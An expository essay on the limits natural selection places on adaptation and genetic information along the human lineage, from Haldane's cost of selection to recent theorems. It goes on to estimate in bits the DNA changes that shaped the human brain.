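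Haldane then worked out how many deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with another. In the simplest case, each animal carries a single copy. Let p be the share of animals with the new version and q the share with the old one, and suppose the old version kills a fraction k of its carriers in each generation. These deaths amount to kq of the population and raise p by about kpq. Dividing the deaths by the rise gives 1/p, so k cancels out. Weaker selection kills fewer animals per generation but takes proportionately longer.

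Integrating 1/p from the new version's starting share p₀ to 1 gives ln(1/p₀). Haldane assumed that the new version had been slightly harmful until the environment changed, so it was rare but already present. If one animal in 10,000 carried it, the total is ln 10,000, or 9.2. Replacing the old version therefore takes 9.2 times as many deaths as there are animals in one generation.

Selection requires more deaths when animals carry two copies of each gene. If one copy of the new version gives half the benefit of two, the total roughly doubles to 20. If one copy gives no benefit, selection can't act on most carriers, and Haldane put the total at about 105 even when the new version starts at 1%. He took 30 as typical. If selection can remove a tenth of each generation, a substitution then requires as many deaths as selection can cause in 300 generations (30/0.1).

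At one substitution every 300 generations, the human branch has had time for about 870 substitutions. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, defends Haldane's argument and allows up to 500,000 generations, assuming a split ten million years ago and 20 years per generation. That gives 1,667 substitutions on each branch. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121* traces this figure to a 1993 book by Walter ReMine and says opponents of evolution cite it as evidence that humans and apes had too little time to diverge.

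Haldane's limit doesn't apply to changes that spread by drift, because they need no selective deaths. The roughly 17 million substitutions on the human branch come to about 65 per generation, which would be impossible if selection had spread them all. Nelson describes how a similar comparison led the geneticist Motoo Kimura to propose that most substitutions are neutral. The limit conflicts only with estimates of how many substitutions were adaptive. The limits of 870 and 1,667 are both close to the bottom of the measured range of 1,000 to 35,000, and well below the middle figure of 10,000.

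### Why the limit is too strict

Much depends on the assumption that selection can remove only a tenth of each generation. Haldane thought this figure plausible but had not measured it, and he also considered a species that could bear one substitution every 43 generations. In his formula, one substitution every n generations reduces average fitness to e^(−30/n) of the best possible. With n = 26, average fitness falls to about 32%. Since an average couple in a stable population has two surviving children, a couple with every favoured version would have about six, which is many but not impossible. At the top of the measured range, with a substitution every 7.4 generations, such a couple would need more than 100.

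But the ideal couple doesn't exist. Nelson presents an argument by the biologist George Williams in which 10,000 favoured versions are spreading at once, each with a 1% advantage, and an average individual lacks 1,000 of them. Someone with the full set would leave about 23,000 times as many offspring as average, which is absurd for a mammal, but the chance of anybody having the full set is less than one in 10^450. If people inherit the versions independently, the number they lack will usually be within 60 of the average. A person who lacks 940 would have about 1.8 times the average number of surviving children. Differences of that size are quite possible, so thousands of versions could spread together.

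John Maynard Smith also pointed out that one death can remove the old versions of many genes at once, especially if the animals that die are those with the fewest favoured versions. According to Nelson, Maynard Smith calculated that selection could act on at least 25,000 genes or other positions at once if half of each generation died in this way. Nelson objects that real populations have finite genomes and leave a finite number of offspring. That is true, but it limits the total number of deaths, not how many old versions each death can remove.

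Haldane considered selecting several genes together but doubted that it would help. In a huge population of bacteria, one cell might carry three rare favourable mutations by chance. If each has a frequency of p₀, the combination has a frequency of p₀³, and the cost of selection for spreading it is ln(1/p₀³), three times the cost for one mutation. This is correct for bacteria that reproduce only by copying themselves. In sexual populations, however, three mutations can spread separately at the same time and later be inherited together by the same descendants.

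Many of the deaths would also happen without selection. Suppose 3,000 young birds compete for 1,000 nesting places. Two thousand will fail to breed whatever their genes, and selection may only affect which ones. Biologists call this soft selection. Under hard selection, an animal with the worse gene dies even if there is room for it. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* makes the argument in its title. Haldane partly anticipated it, noting that a moderate loss of offspring has little effect where a species is crowded, but he thought it would matter at the edges of the species' range, where it needs all its young to maintain its numbers.

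In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow discuss William Feller's objection that the cost may be much lower than Haldane calculated, because Haldane ignored changes in population size as the fitter version spreads. The cost also falls if the favoured version is already common. Starting from one copy in ten instead of one in 10,000 reduces ln(1/p₀) from 9.2 to 2.3.

Nelson prefers to count the births a substitution requires, and one of his calculations gives a much looser limit. For a mutation to grow from one carrier to 10,000 in 300 generations, its carriers need to leave an average of only 1.03 surviving offspring each, since 1.03 to the power of 300 is roughly 10,000. If women had five children on average and all the carriers' children survived, the mutation could spread this far in ten generations. At that rate, Nelson concludes, at most 50,000 substitutions could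 have occurred one after another in 500,000 generations, and "the dilemma remains". In 260,000 generations the number would be 26,000. This assumes an extreme case, but the number is well above the measured middle figure even without overlap between substitutions.

Haldane wrote that his conclusions "will probably need drastic revision". He was right that adaptation requires deaths and enough births to make up for them. But his figure of 300 generations per gene substitution is a rough estimate for one set of circumstances, so it can't rule out the number of adaptive changes inferred from DNA.

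### Kimura and Worden count in bits

Kimura converted the cost of selection into information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined the information in a change as the negative logarithm of its probability of occurring by chance. A version carried by one individual in 10,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance of taking over by drift, so if selection makes it take over, the gain is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Haldane's cost for the same change is ln 10,000, or 9.2. The two differ only in the base of the logarithm, so dividing the cost by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits.

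Kimura estimated that a typical species has a substitution load (the fitness lost while selection replaces one gene variant with another) of 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to a gain of 0.29 bits of genetic information. He based this on the hypothesis that evolution tends to minimise the total loss of fitness from genetic causes, and did not measure actual deaths. He concluded that animals could have gained around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. At 0.29 bits per generation, the human branch would have gained about 75,000 bits.

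In 1995 Worden used the number of offspring to derive a limit on how fast selection can add information to a genome. If each pair has N offspring and the population is stable, two of them survive on average. Selection can therefore choose at most one in every N/2, which adds at most log₂(N/2) bits per generation. The limit is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for 16. For humans with five children per couple, it would be about 1.3 bits. This limit applies to all traits combined, including disease resistance and digestion, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation.

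Worden (2022) uses the limit to compare the recent human additions with the whole design of the brain. Animals with complex eyes, and presumably complex brains, existed 540 million years ago. Worden allows about 100 million generations since then and a tenth of a bit per generation for the nervous system, which gives at most about 10 million bits for any animal brain. The human brain grew rapidly over only about two million years, less than 1% of the total time. He concludes that the design added in humans is at most a few per cent of the whole.

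In a passage on language, the paper equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. With generations of 20 to 25 years, the correct number is 80,000 to 100,000. The mistake doesn't overturn Worden's conclusion. At a tenth of a bit per generation, 100,000 generations would add 10,000 bits, or 0.1% of 10 million bits. Even at one bit per generation, the 260,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees would add only 2.6%.

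A bigger problem is that Worden compares two maximum values. The 10 million bits are the most that an animal brain could have accumulated, and the actual amount could be smaller if much of the selection in those 100 million generations only removed harmful mutations or reversed earlier changes. With 1 million inherited bits and 100,000 new ones, for example, the human addition would be 10% of the older design. So even if the speed limit is correct, it can't establish by itself that the percentage is small.

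### MacKay's case for sexual reproduction

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, as Worden describes it, each individual has a genome of G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains at most about 1 bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents also mix their genomes through recombination.

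Suppose G is 10,000 and the genomes start out random. Individuals will have about 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half will average about 5,040. Their children inherit a mixture of positions from two parents, so they also average about 5,040 but still differ from one another by nearly as much as before. Selecting the fitter half again adds almost another 40. Without recombination, the descendants of the few best genomes soon take over, and further progress requires new mutations.

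The general advantage of exchanging DNA is that useful mutations can arise in different individuals and come together later, as Neher, Shraiman and Fisher (2011) explain in *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations*. Without exchange, a combination of mutations can take over only if all of them arise in the same line of descent.

Worden's first objection is that MacKay counted good positions in the genome, whereas Worden's own limit applies to information expressed in traits. If the only visible trait in the example is the total number of good positions, going from a spread of 50 to a population of identical individuals counts as less than 8 bits on Worden's measure, even though selection has settled all 10,000 positions.

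The different definitions only partly reconcile the two results. Suppose each of the 10,000 positions also controls a separate visible trait, such as the colour of one spot. Each trait would start out split about evenly in the population and end up the same in everyone, so Worden's measure would rise by 1 bit per position, or 10,000 bits. In a large population with free recombination, MacKay's kind of selection would take roughly 200 to 300 generations to achieve this, which is more than 30 bits per generation. Each couple has only four offspring, for which Worden's limit is 1 bit per generation, so the limit can't hold for every sexual population.

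Worden's second objection is that treating fitness as a sum of separate contributions is wildly unrealistic. How a protein folds depends on its amino acids in a complicated way, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one step fails. He argues that a brain is similar, because certain cells must connect to some types of cell and not to others, and an error in one detail can ruin the rest. He describes fitness as closer to a product of many terms than to a sum.

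MacKay's argument still holds when fitness effects multiply. If 100 changes each multiply fitness by 1.01, individuals with more of them are fitter, and selection can favour all 100 at once. MacKay also tried a model in which some positions affected fitness in pairs, and the gain was still on the order of √G. The argument fails when a change is useful only in combination with several others, because recombination then breaks up good combinations as well as creating them.

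Worden illustrates his view with a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion, so he divides the process into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage takes around 130 generations to spread, so all ten take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. But the calculation assumes that each stage can begin only after the previous one has spread. If the ten improvements were useful separately, they could spread at the same time, and all ten would take little longer than one.

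Which case is more realistic depends on the trait. Brain size probably depends on many changes with small, largely separate effects, which fits MacKay's model fairly well. A new circuit with several essential parts would be closer to Worden's. MacKay's rate is much too high for humans if G stands for the whole genome, because selection can only act on positions that vary. Two copies of an ape genome differ at about one letter in a thousand, and most of those differences have little effect. If 10,000 useful positions varied, the square root of G would be 100, not the roughly 10,000 Worden quotes for a human genome of 100 million bits.

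### Yudkowsky's 25-megabyte bound

Yudkowsky's bound limits how much information selection can preserve, not how fast it can add more. His essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* combined Worden's limit with an older principle, "one mutation, one death". A harmful mutation causes one death on average before it disappears, whether it is certain to kill its first carrier or kills only one carrier in 10,000 and spreads to more people first. Each letter that matters therefore needs the same amount of selection to protect it, however small its effect.

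Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation. Yudkowsky assumed that selection supplies about 1 bit per generation and concluded that selection could protect only about 100 million letters. At 2 bits each, those letters hold 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky withdrew the calculation after his computer simulation failed to reproduce it. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information selection could preserve grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would therefore quadruple the amount, rather than double it as in Yudkowsky's formula. In an addendum, Yudkowsky asked readers not to cite his specific bound, but maintained that evolution has some kind of speed limit.

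According to a summary of the discussion on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, the error is overlooking that one death can remove many mutations, even though each mutation may cause one death. Individuals with unusually many harmful mutations are the most likely to die, and their deaths remove all of those mutations.

The inverse square follows from the same arithmetic as MacKay's result. Suppose that G letters matter and that the worse half of the population dies each generation. If a large share of the letters are already faulty, these deaths remove roughly √G faults from the average genome, while copying adds G/100,000,000 new ones. The two balance when √G is 100 million, so G is about 10^16, over three million times the length of the human genome. This shows that "one mutation, one death" can't by itself produce a limit of 25 megabytes. It isn't an estimate of what the genome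 contains, because real selection is far less precise than the calculation assumes.

Hledík and colleagues found a similar contrast between strong and weak selection. When selection is strong enough to remove each bad mutation as soon as it appears, it can maintain about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate per position. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million, that is 69 million bits, roughly the scale of Yudkowsky's bound. Very weak selection with recombination can maintain about N/μ bits, where N is the population size, or a trillion bits for a population of 10,000. The human genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, so its length would set the limit long before selection did. The old limits work better for organisms that don't recombine.

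### The 2022 theorem

Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit that covers both sexual and asexual populations. In any one generation, selected information can increase by at most kN × C. N is the population size, and k is 1 if selection acts on one parent of each offspring and 2 if it acts on both. C is the cost of selection, which depends on how much fitness varies:

C = sum of x × w × log₂ w over all genotypes,

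where x is a genotype's share of the population and w is its fitness divided by the average.

The formula treats reproduction in a sexual population as a series of draws, with 2N parents drawn to produce the next generation. Without selection, every individual has the same chance of being drawn. Selection gives fitter individuals a better chance, and C measures how far the chances in each draw depart from equal. If half the population has fitness 10% above average and the other half 10% below, C is 0.0072 bits per draw. For 10,000 people there are 20,000 draws, so the limit is 144 bits per generation.

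The cost C is at most the variance in relative fitness divided by ln 2. For a variance of 0.1, C is at most 0.144 bits. With N = 10,000 and k = 2, selected information could then grow by at most about 2,900 bits per generation. If selection is weak throughout, C is half as large for the same variance, and the limit falls to about 1,440 bits.

Weak selection adds much more information per unit of cost than strong selection. In the most extreme case of strong selection, only one individual reproduces, and its version of a gene takes over in a single generation. If the population has 10,000 copies of the gene, this produces 13.3 bits. But all the draws have the same result, so those after the first add no information, and the yield is just 1 bit per unit of cost. When selection is very weak, each draw is slightly biased toward the favored version, and thousands of these small biases add up.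 The yield can then approach N bits per unit of cost.

The difference explains why Kimura and Worden arrived at much stricter limits. Hledík and colleagues note that both ignored chance by treating the spread of a favoured genetic variant as predictable. In a real population, random drift determines whether many mutations spread or disappear, and a small amount of selection can add information by slightly changing the odds.

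The same paper gives a formula for the information gained when a single new mutation either spreads or disappears. If its chance of spreading to everyone is f, and the population has N copies of the gene, the gain is:

f × log₂(Nf) + (1 − f) × log₂[N(1 − f)/(N − 1)].

A mutation with an advantage of about 1% has roughly a 2% chance of spreading through the population. If the population carries 10,000 copies of the gene, drift alone would give the mutation a 0.01% chance, so selection makes success 200 times as likely. The first term, for success, is 0.02 × log₂ 200, or 0.153 bits. The second, for failure, is about −0.028 bits, because selection makes failure slightly less likely. The total is 0.125 bits per new mutation. Since only one in 50 succeeds, that is about 6 bits for each mutation that spreads. For a population of 10,000 people, who carry 20,000 copies, the figure would be about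 7 bits.

Kimura's method would give more than 13 bits for the same substitution because it assumes the mutation was certain to spread. The lower figure is more realistic because the mutation would probably have disappeared if evolution had run again, even though selection greatly improved its odds.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on how fast selection can add information. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of about 10,000 could in principle gain 600 million bits, or 10% of the human genome's capacity, in a million generations. They don't believe this happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. Much of the variation in fitness is also used up in removing new harmful mutations, which preserves information without adding any.

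### Which limits matter for humans

The limits give very different totals for the 260,000 generations on the human branch:

| Limit | Most that selection could add | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 870 substitutions | A tenth of each generation dies selectively, and each substitution needs its own deaths |
| Kimura | 75,000 bits | The cost is 0.199 per generation, and favoured versions always succeed |
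| Worden | 340,000 bits | Couples have five children, and useful changes can't spread independently |
| Hledík and colleagues | 750 million bits | The population is 10,000 and the variance in fitness is 0.1 |

Only the last limit is proven for sexual populations in general, and it is too loose to constrain the human case. One adaptive substitution every 26 generations, at 6 bits each, adds about 0.24 bits per generation, thousands of times less than the theorem permits. This rate is also below Worden's limit of 1.3 bits, and even 35,000 adaptive substitutions would add only about 0.8 bits per generation. The measured number of adaptive changes is therefore plausible whether or not Worden is right, though his limit is on information in traits rather than in DNA.

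Worden's limit is still a reasonable guide for a complex feature whose parts are each useless until the previous ones are in place. Recombination can't speed up the evolution of such a feature much, because there is only one improvement to select at a time. The limit isn't reliable for a trait like brain size, which many independent changes can affect.

The supply of useful mutations may limit adaptation more than the number of deaths does. Nelson estimates that a population of 10,000 people produces about a million new mutations per generation, of which perhaps one is beneficial. If that mutation gave an advantage of 0.01%, it would have about a 0.02% chance of spreading through the population, so 500,000 generations would produce about 100 adaptive substitutions. But the estimate of one useful mutation in a million comes from bacteria in a laboratory. If the true proportion in humans were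 one in 10,000, the same calculation would give about 10,000 substitutions. Nobody knows the human proportion well enough to choose between these figures, so the DNA comparisons are a better guide to how much adaptation took place.

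## What do the counts come to in bits?

Description length is the number of bits needed to list a set of changes. It is the easiest kind of genetic information to calculate because it depends only on how many letters changed and how long the genome is.

### The cost of listing a change

Suppose n letters changed in a genome of G letters. Listing the positions takes log₂ G bits per change, or 31.5 bits in a genome of 3 billion letters. But the order of the list doesn't matter. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to order n entries, so leaving out the order saves log₂ n! bits. For large n, that is about n × (log₂ n − 1.44) bits. Subtracting this from the n × log₂ G bits in the full list leaves about n × (log₂(G/n) + 1.44) bits for the positions.

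Each entry also needs a new letter. There are only three possibilities, because the new letter must differ from the old one, so this takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The total is therefore:

description length ≈ n × (log₂(G/n) + 1.44 + 1.58) bits.

G/n is the average distance between changes. If every block of G/n letters contained exactly one change, log₂(G/n) bits would specify its position in the block. Real changes are scattered, so some blocks have none and others have several. Recording that unevenness takes another 1.44 bits per change.

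In the invented stretch of 1,024 letters with ten changes, the simplest code needed 120 bits. Leaving out the order saves 22 bits, and choosing among three letters instead of four saves another 4, which brings the total down to 94. The formula gives 97 because it is an approximation, but the error is negligible when there are thousands of changes.

A blog post, *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022), provides a rough check of the formula against real genomes. It puts the difference between one person's genome and a standard reference at about 4 megabytes. The formula gives 4.9 megabytes if the two genomes differ at one letter in a thousand.

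The formula gives a slightly high figure, partly because it treats every position as equally likely to change. A quarter of the differences between humans and chimpanzees involve the 2.1% of letters that mutate most often. A code that took this into account would save about 0.6 bits per change.

### From counts to bits

The table applies the formula to a genome of 3 billion letters, except in the last two rows, which show how much information selection could have added in 260,000 generations at two assumed rates. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits and a megabyte is 8 million.

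| What is counted | Number | Bits for each | Total bits | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All substitutions on the human branch | 17.5 million | 10.4 | 183 million | 23 MB |
| Strictly fixed substitutions | 5,731,772 | 12.1 | 69 million | 8.6 MB |
| Strictly fixed substitutions in regulatory DNA | 561,410 | 15.4 | 8.7 million | 1.1 MB |
| Changes that altered activity in cartilage cells | 15,077 | 20.6 | 311,000 | 39 KB |
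| Regulatory changes in the developing brain, high estimate | 100,000 | 17.9 | 1.8 million | 224 KB |
| Same, for one type of neural cell | 10,000 | 21.2 | 212,000 | 27 KB |
| Same, low estimate | 3,000 | 23.0 | 69,000 | 9 KB |
| Adaptive substitutions that affect the brain | 1,000–5,000 | 24.5–22.2 | 25,000–111,000 | 3–14 KB |
| Adaptive substitutions under Haldane's limit, as Nelson calculated it | 1,667 | 23.8 | 40,000 | 5 KB |
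| Selection at 1 bit per generation | 260,000 generations | – | 260,000 | 33 KB |
| Selection at 0.1 bits per generation | 260,000 generations | – | 26,000 | 3 KB |

Shorter lists take more bits per entry because the changes are further apart. The 10,000 changes in a neural cell type make up 1/1,750 of all the substitutions on the human branch, but listing them takes 1/860 of the bits needed to list all the substitutions.

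The cartilage row counts each of the 15,077 differences as a single change, but Yan and colleagues tested neighbouring substitutions together. The sequences in a pair differed at about 1.5 letters on average, and the assay can't show which letter was responsible. If the 15,077 pairs have the average number of changes, listing every change could take about 460,000 bits instead of 311,000. The row also measures cartilage rather than brain, although Yan and colleagues expect many of the differences to appear in other tissues, because regulatory changes tend to have similar effects across cell types.

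A reader who already had a map of regulatory DNA could locate the changes with fewer bits. The likely promoters and enhancers in the cartilage study cover 7.62% of the genome, and searching only that part saves 3.7 bits per change. This would shrink the list of 10,000 neural changes from 212,000 bits to about 175,000, not counting the bits needed to describe the map.

At 1 bit per generation, the result is 260,000 bits, which is close to the 212,000 bits for the neural changes only by coincidence. The rates of 1 bit and 0.1 bits per generation both come from Worden, who used 0.1 bits only as an illustration. They apply to information in traits, not to the length of a list of DNA changes.

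### Nielsen's 125 million bits

Michael Nielsen estimated the genetic difference between the two brains in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He started with 125 million letters that differ between the human and chimpanzee genomes, which is 250 million bits at 2 bits per letter. He then assumed, "for the sake of argument", that about half of those bits account for the differences between the brains, which leaves 125 million bits.

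The 125 million letters match the totals in Varki and Altheide's *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, which gives about 35 million single-letter differences and 90 million letters in insertions and deletions. But 2 bits can identify a letter without recording its position. With positions included, the 35 million single-letter differences alone would need about 330 million bits, more than Nielsen allowed for all the differences.

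His method errs in the opposite direction for insertions and deletions. The list needs only the position and length of each deleted stretch of chimpanzee DNA, however many letters it contains. Positions and lengths for the five million insertions and deletions would take about 70 million bits, and spelling out the roughly 45 million letters that only humans have would take at most another 90 million.

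A complete list of the changes needed to turn a chimpanzee genome into a human one would therefore take up to about 490 million bits, nearly twice Nielsen's total. About half of the entries would undo changes on the chimpanzee branch. The other half, about 245 million bits, would record changes on the human branch, so Nielsen's 250 million is close to the right figure for the human branch alone.

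The weakest step by far is assigning half of the total to the brain. Nielsen said nobody knew the true fraction, and he wrote before most of the large experiments on regulatory DNA. Even the high estimate of 100,000 regulatory changes in the developing brain comes to only 1.8 million bits. Nielsen's figure is about 70 times that, and about 590 times the 212,000 bits for one type of neural cell.

Nielsen allowed for an error of this kind in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, noting that 125 million bits could be a huge overestimate and that most of them might only fine-tune minor details. He also converted the total into English text, at about 1 bit per letter, and got 25 million words, about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. By the same conversion, 212,000 bits is about 42,000 words, the length of a short novel.

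Nielsen used his estimate of 125 million bits to argue that the genome can't specify every connection in the brain. Describing 100 trillion connections with ten numbers each would take about 70 quadrillion bits, around half a billion times more. But the brain's connections don't all depend on the DNA that differs between humans and chimpanzees, so the fair comparison is with the whole genome, which can hold about 6 billion bits. His conclusion still holds, because the connections would need about 12 million times more than that.

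### A forum estimate of 25,000 bits

A commenter on an online forum arrived at a far smaller number, about 25,000 bits. The commenter started with about 2,700 HARs, at least 250 of which seem to work as enhancers in the developing brain. They allowed around 30 bits to specify a position in the genome and suggested that the changes within each HAR may be small, as they were in *FOXP2*. They got the total by "multiplying all that" but didn't show the steps.

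The result implies 100 bits for each HAR, or about three changes at a little over 30 bits each, which is reasonable. By the averages given earlier, a HAR has about 4.4 human changes, so the 250 HARs would contain about 1,100. The formula gives 27,000 bits for a list of that length. A better code would give the location of each HAR once, in about 25 bits, and then describe the changes inside it in another 37 bits, reducing the total to around 15,000 bits.

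The comment's arithmetic is therefore correct, but its count leaves out many relevant differences. Whalen and colleagues found signs of regulatory activity in the brain for 1,846 HARs, over seven times as many as the comment used. Including them all would raise the total to about 110,000 bits, even with the more efficient code. More importantly, almost all the substitutions on the human branch lie outside HARs, and some of those affect the brain too. The commenter acknowledged that many other genes and promoters could be involved.

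There is also an error in the other direction, because many of the changes in HARs had no measurable effect in neural cells. Still, 25,000 bits is more likely to be too low than too high for a list of all the regulatory changes in the developing brain. It matches the bottom of the range for adaptive substitutions that affect the brain, but only because a list of 1,000 such substitutions is about as long as a list of 1,100 changes in HARs.

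Another commenter objected that one regulatory change can influence many genes, so its effect is hard to express as a single number of bits. That is a good reason not to treat description length as a measure of importance.

### What moves the answer most

The total depends much more on which changes are included than on how they are encoded. A better code might save a few bits out of 21. Nielsen's total and the forum's total differ by a factor of 5,000, almost entirely because one includes half of all the differences between the genomes and the other only 250 short stretches.

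The largest uncertainty is how many changes have effects too weak for reporter assays to detect. If one in ten of the 17.5 million substitutions slightly affected the brain, listing them would take about 24 million bits, over 100 times the total for one type of neural cell.

Those extra entries might carry very little selected information. In the earlier example, weak selection acts on 1,000 positions that affect brain size. If half of the positions end up with a new letter, listing those 500 changes takes about 12,800 bits. But selection has only shifted the odds at each position from 50% to 55%. That amounts to 0.007 bits per position, or about 7 bits for all 1,000, and nearly everything else in the list is due to chance.

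#### Long changes can be cheap

A duplication can add tens of thousands of letters, but the older genome already contains them. Describing the duplication therefore takes only about 80 bits, enough to specify where the copied stretch starts, how long it is and where the copy goes. Spelling out the 70,000-letter duplication behind *NOTCH2NL* at 2 bits per letter would take 140,000 bits, two-thirds as many as all 10,000 neural changes. The roughly 100 human gene duplications need about 8,000 bits in total, plus the bits needed to list later changes to the copies.

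*ARHGAP11B* is cheaper still for what it seems to do. One duplication and one substitution come to about 113 bits.

#### Other changes might have worked

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify exactly which changes happened, even if many others would have had the same effect. A genome of 3 billion letters has 9 billion possible single-letter changes, so specifying one takes 33 bits. If 1,000 of them could have increased the activity of the same gene by the same amount, selection only needed to produce any one of the 1,000, which takes 23 bits. If a million could have, it takes 13 bits.

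DNA probably often contains less than 2 bits per letter. Hledík and colleagues argue that this is true even of DNA under detectable selection, because other sequences could do the same job. For example, several combinations of letters specify the same amino acid, and a binding site can often work with a slightly different sequence or in a slightly different place.

The number of bits also depends on the size of each mutation's effect. By the earlier calculation, about 17 changes of 6.5% each could have tripled the size of the brain, and so could about 1,100 changes of 0.1% each. Listing the 17 would take around 500 bits, and listing the 1,100 would take about 27,000. The same increase in size can therefore take about 50 times as many bits, depending on which mutations happened to be available.

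#### A letter can matter without carrying 2 bits

In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) show why counting the letters that selection now protects may not avoid these problems. At least 7% of the human genome is under selection against change, and the whole sequence takes about 700 megabytes to store, so this method would put the information from selection at 49 megabytes or more.

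The test of the method uses a standard mathematical model of evolution in which the effect of each letter can depend on other letters. A population starts with a random genome. Useful mutations spread one at a time until any further single-letter change would be harmful. If the letters don't interact, selection eventually puts the best letter at every position, and 2 bits per letter is correct.

If every letter interacts with every other, evolution soon gets stuck. A genome of L letters gains only about ln(3L − 1) useful mutations before it stops, or about 17 for 5 million letters. Changing any letter would then do harm, so every letter is protected, and counting protected letters gives 10 million bits. But nearly all of that sequence is still random, and the 17 useful mutations take only about 360 bits to list by the formula above.

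Real genomes lie between these extremes. The model matters for the human branch because experiments that reverse human changes one at a time would have a similar problem. Reversing a change may harm a human neuron only because later changes came to depend on it. The experiment would then show that the human brain needs the change now, but not that selection had to find that particular one.

Peck and Waxman propose measuring how much the theory of natural selection improves predictions about what organisms are like, given how well each possible type would reproduce. The measure can use traits as well as DNA. Applying it to the human brain would require knowing the fitness of a huge range of possible brains, and nobody has that information.

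### A range for the brain

The best range for the human branch is about 3,000 to 2.4 million bits, or less than half a kilobyte to 300 kilobytes. The ends are far apart mainly because they measure different things.

The low end is the estimate of how much information selection added to the brain. Selection probably favoured 1,000 to 5,000 substitutions that affect the brain. Under the assumptions used earlier, each successful change adds about 6 bits of selected information if its advantage is 1%, and about 3 bits if its advantage is 0.1%. The total is therefore 3,000 to 30,000 bits, with about 10,000 as a reasonable middle figure. This leaves out selection too weak or too scattered to appear in counts of adaptive substitutions.

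The high end, 2.4 million bits, is an estimate of how long a list of the relevant DNA changes could be. It includes 100,000 regulatory changes and all of the 40,000 or so amino-acid changes on the human branch, although many of those probably don't affect the brain. The list could be much longer if it had to include every change with an effect too small for current experiments to detect. A middle figure for the regulatory changes alone is about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes.

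Neither figure measures the minimum number of changes needed to produce a human brain. That minimum could be much smaller than the number of changes that actually happened, because some of those cancelled each other out and others had no lasting benefit. No experiment has come close to measuring it.

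## How much of the brain's design was in place before the split?

The list of regulatory changes in the developing brain comes to about 200,000 bits, but building a brain from it would also require an ape genome and a cell that can read that genome. Information theorists call this kind of measure a conditional description length, the number of bits needed to describe one thing to someone who already has another.

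### A short patch for a long program

Software updates work in the same way. Suppose a 250-megabyte photo editor can open only four pictures at once, and a 25-kilobyte patch raises the limit to several thousand. Someone who owns the old version needs only the patch, while a new customer needs all 250 megabytes. The patch contains no code for reading image files or drawing on a screen, because the old program already does those things. Its size is also a poor guide to how much the program will improve, since raising a limit might take a few bytes and correcting the spelling in every menu might take thousands.

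For genomes, the relationship is:

L(human) ≤ L(chimpanzee) + L(human | chimpanzee),

where L is description length and the vertical bar means "given". Writing out a human genome takes 6 billion bits, but turning a chimpanzee genome into a human one takes at most about 490 million. The changes that matter for the brain are a tiny part of that.

### How long is the older program?

Counting the whole genome greatly overestimates the older design, because most of the genome can change without harm. The share that natural selection protects is a better measure.

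Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species. They scored how much each letter of the human genome had changed across the mammals, then compared the scores with those of old transposable elements that probably have no function. At least 332 million letters, or 10.7% of the genome, had changed less than this comparison predicted. The team could identify only 101 million of these protected letters individually, and the rest are known only as a statistical estimate. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, gives the same total as 11.6% because he divides by a smaller genome length.

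An older estimate is somewhat lower. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) compared pairs of mammals and found more long stretches without insertions or deletions (indels) than chance would leave, presumably because selection had removed indels that landed in useful DNA. They estimated that selection protects 7.1–9.2% of the genome, or 220 to 286 million letters.

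Both methods depend on comparing species, so they could miss DNA that became useful recently. Di and colleagues instead used variation among living people and estimated that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the non-coding genome. The three quite different methods give similar totals, but they don't always pick out the same letters. The 5% of non-coding DNA most conserved across mammals contained less than a fifth of the harmful mutations in the data from living people.

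Much of the protected DNA is younger than the first mammals. Rands and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the human genome has stayed under selection in both humans and mice since their lineages split. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports that elements conserved in primates cover 5.1% of the human genome, and that many regulatory sites are conserved only in primates.

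Very little of the human genome's functional DNA is likely to be younger than the split from chimpanzees. Rands and colleagues estimate that non-coding DNA under selection has a half-life of about 127 million years, meaning that half of today's total was not under selection that long ago. At a constant rate, about 3.5% would have become functional in the last 6.5 million years. But the estimate is based on substitutions rather than years, and the human branch has accumulated them slowly. Using its 0.0061 substitutions per letter lowers the figure to about 1.5%. Protein-coding DNA has a half-life of over a billion years, so almost all of it was already in use at the split. These are averages, and a stretch of DNA can keep its function while the details change, but they suggest that at least 96% of the human genome's functional DNA was already functional in the common ancestor.

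Chimpanzees don't seem to have less of this DNA, either. When Christmas and colleagues repeated their analysis on the chimpanzee genome, they found at least 359 million protected letters, slightly more than in humans. They caution that differences in data quality may explain the gap.

#### The brain's share

Nobody has measured how much of the protected DNA the brain needs, and the answer depends partly on whether we count genes that neurons share with other cells, such as those for repairing DNA and producing energy. The brain's share could be anywhere from far below half without these genes to well above half with them. The calculation here uses a half, with a range from a quarter to three quarters.

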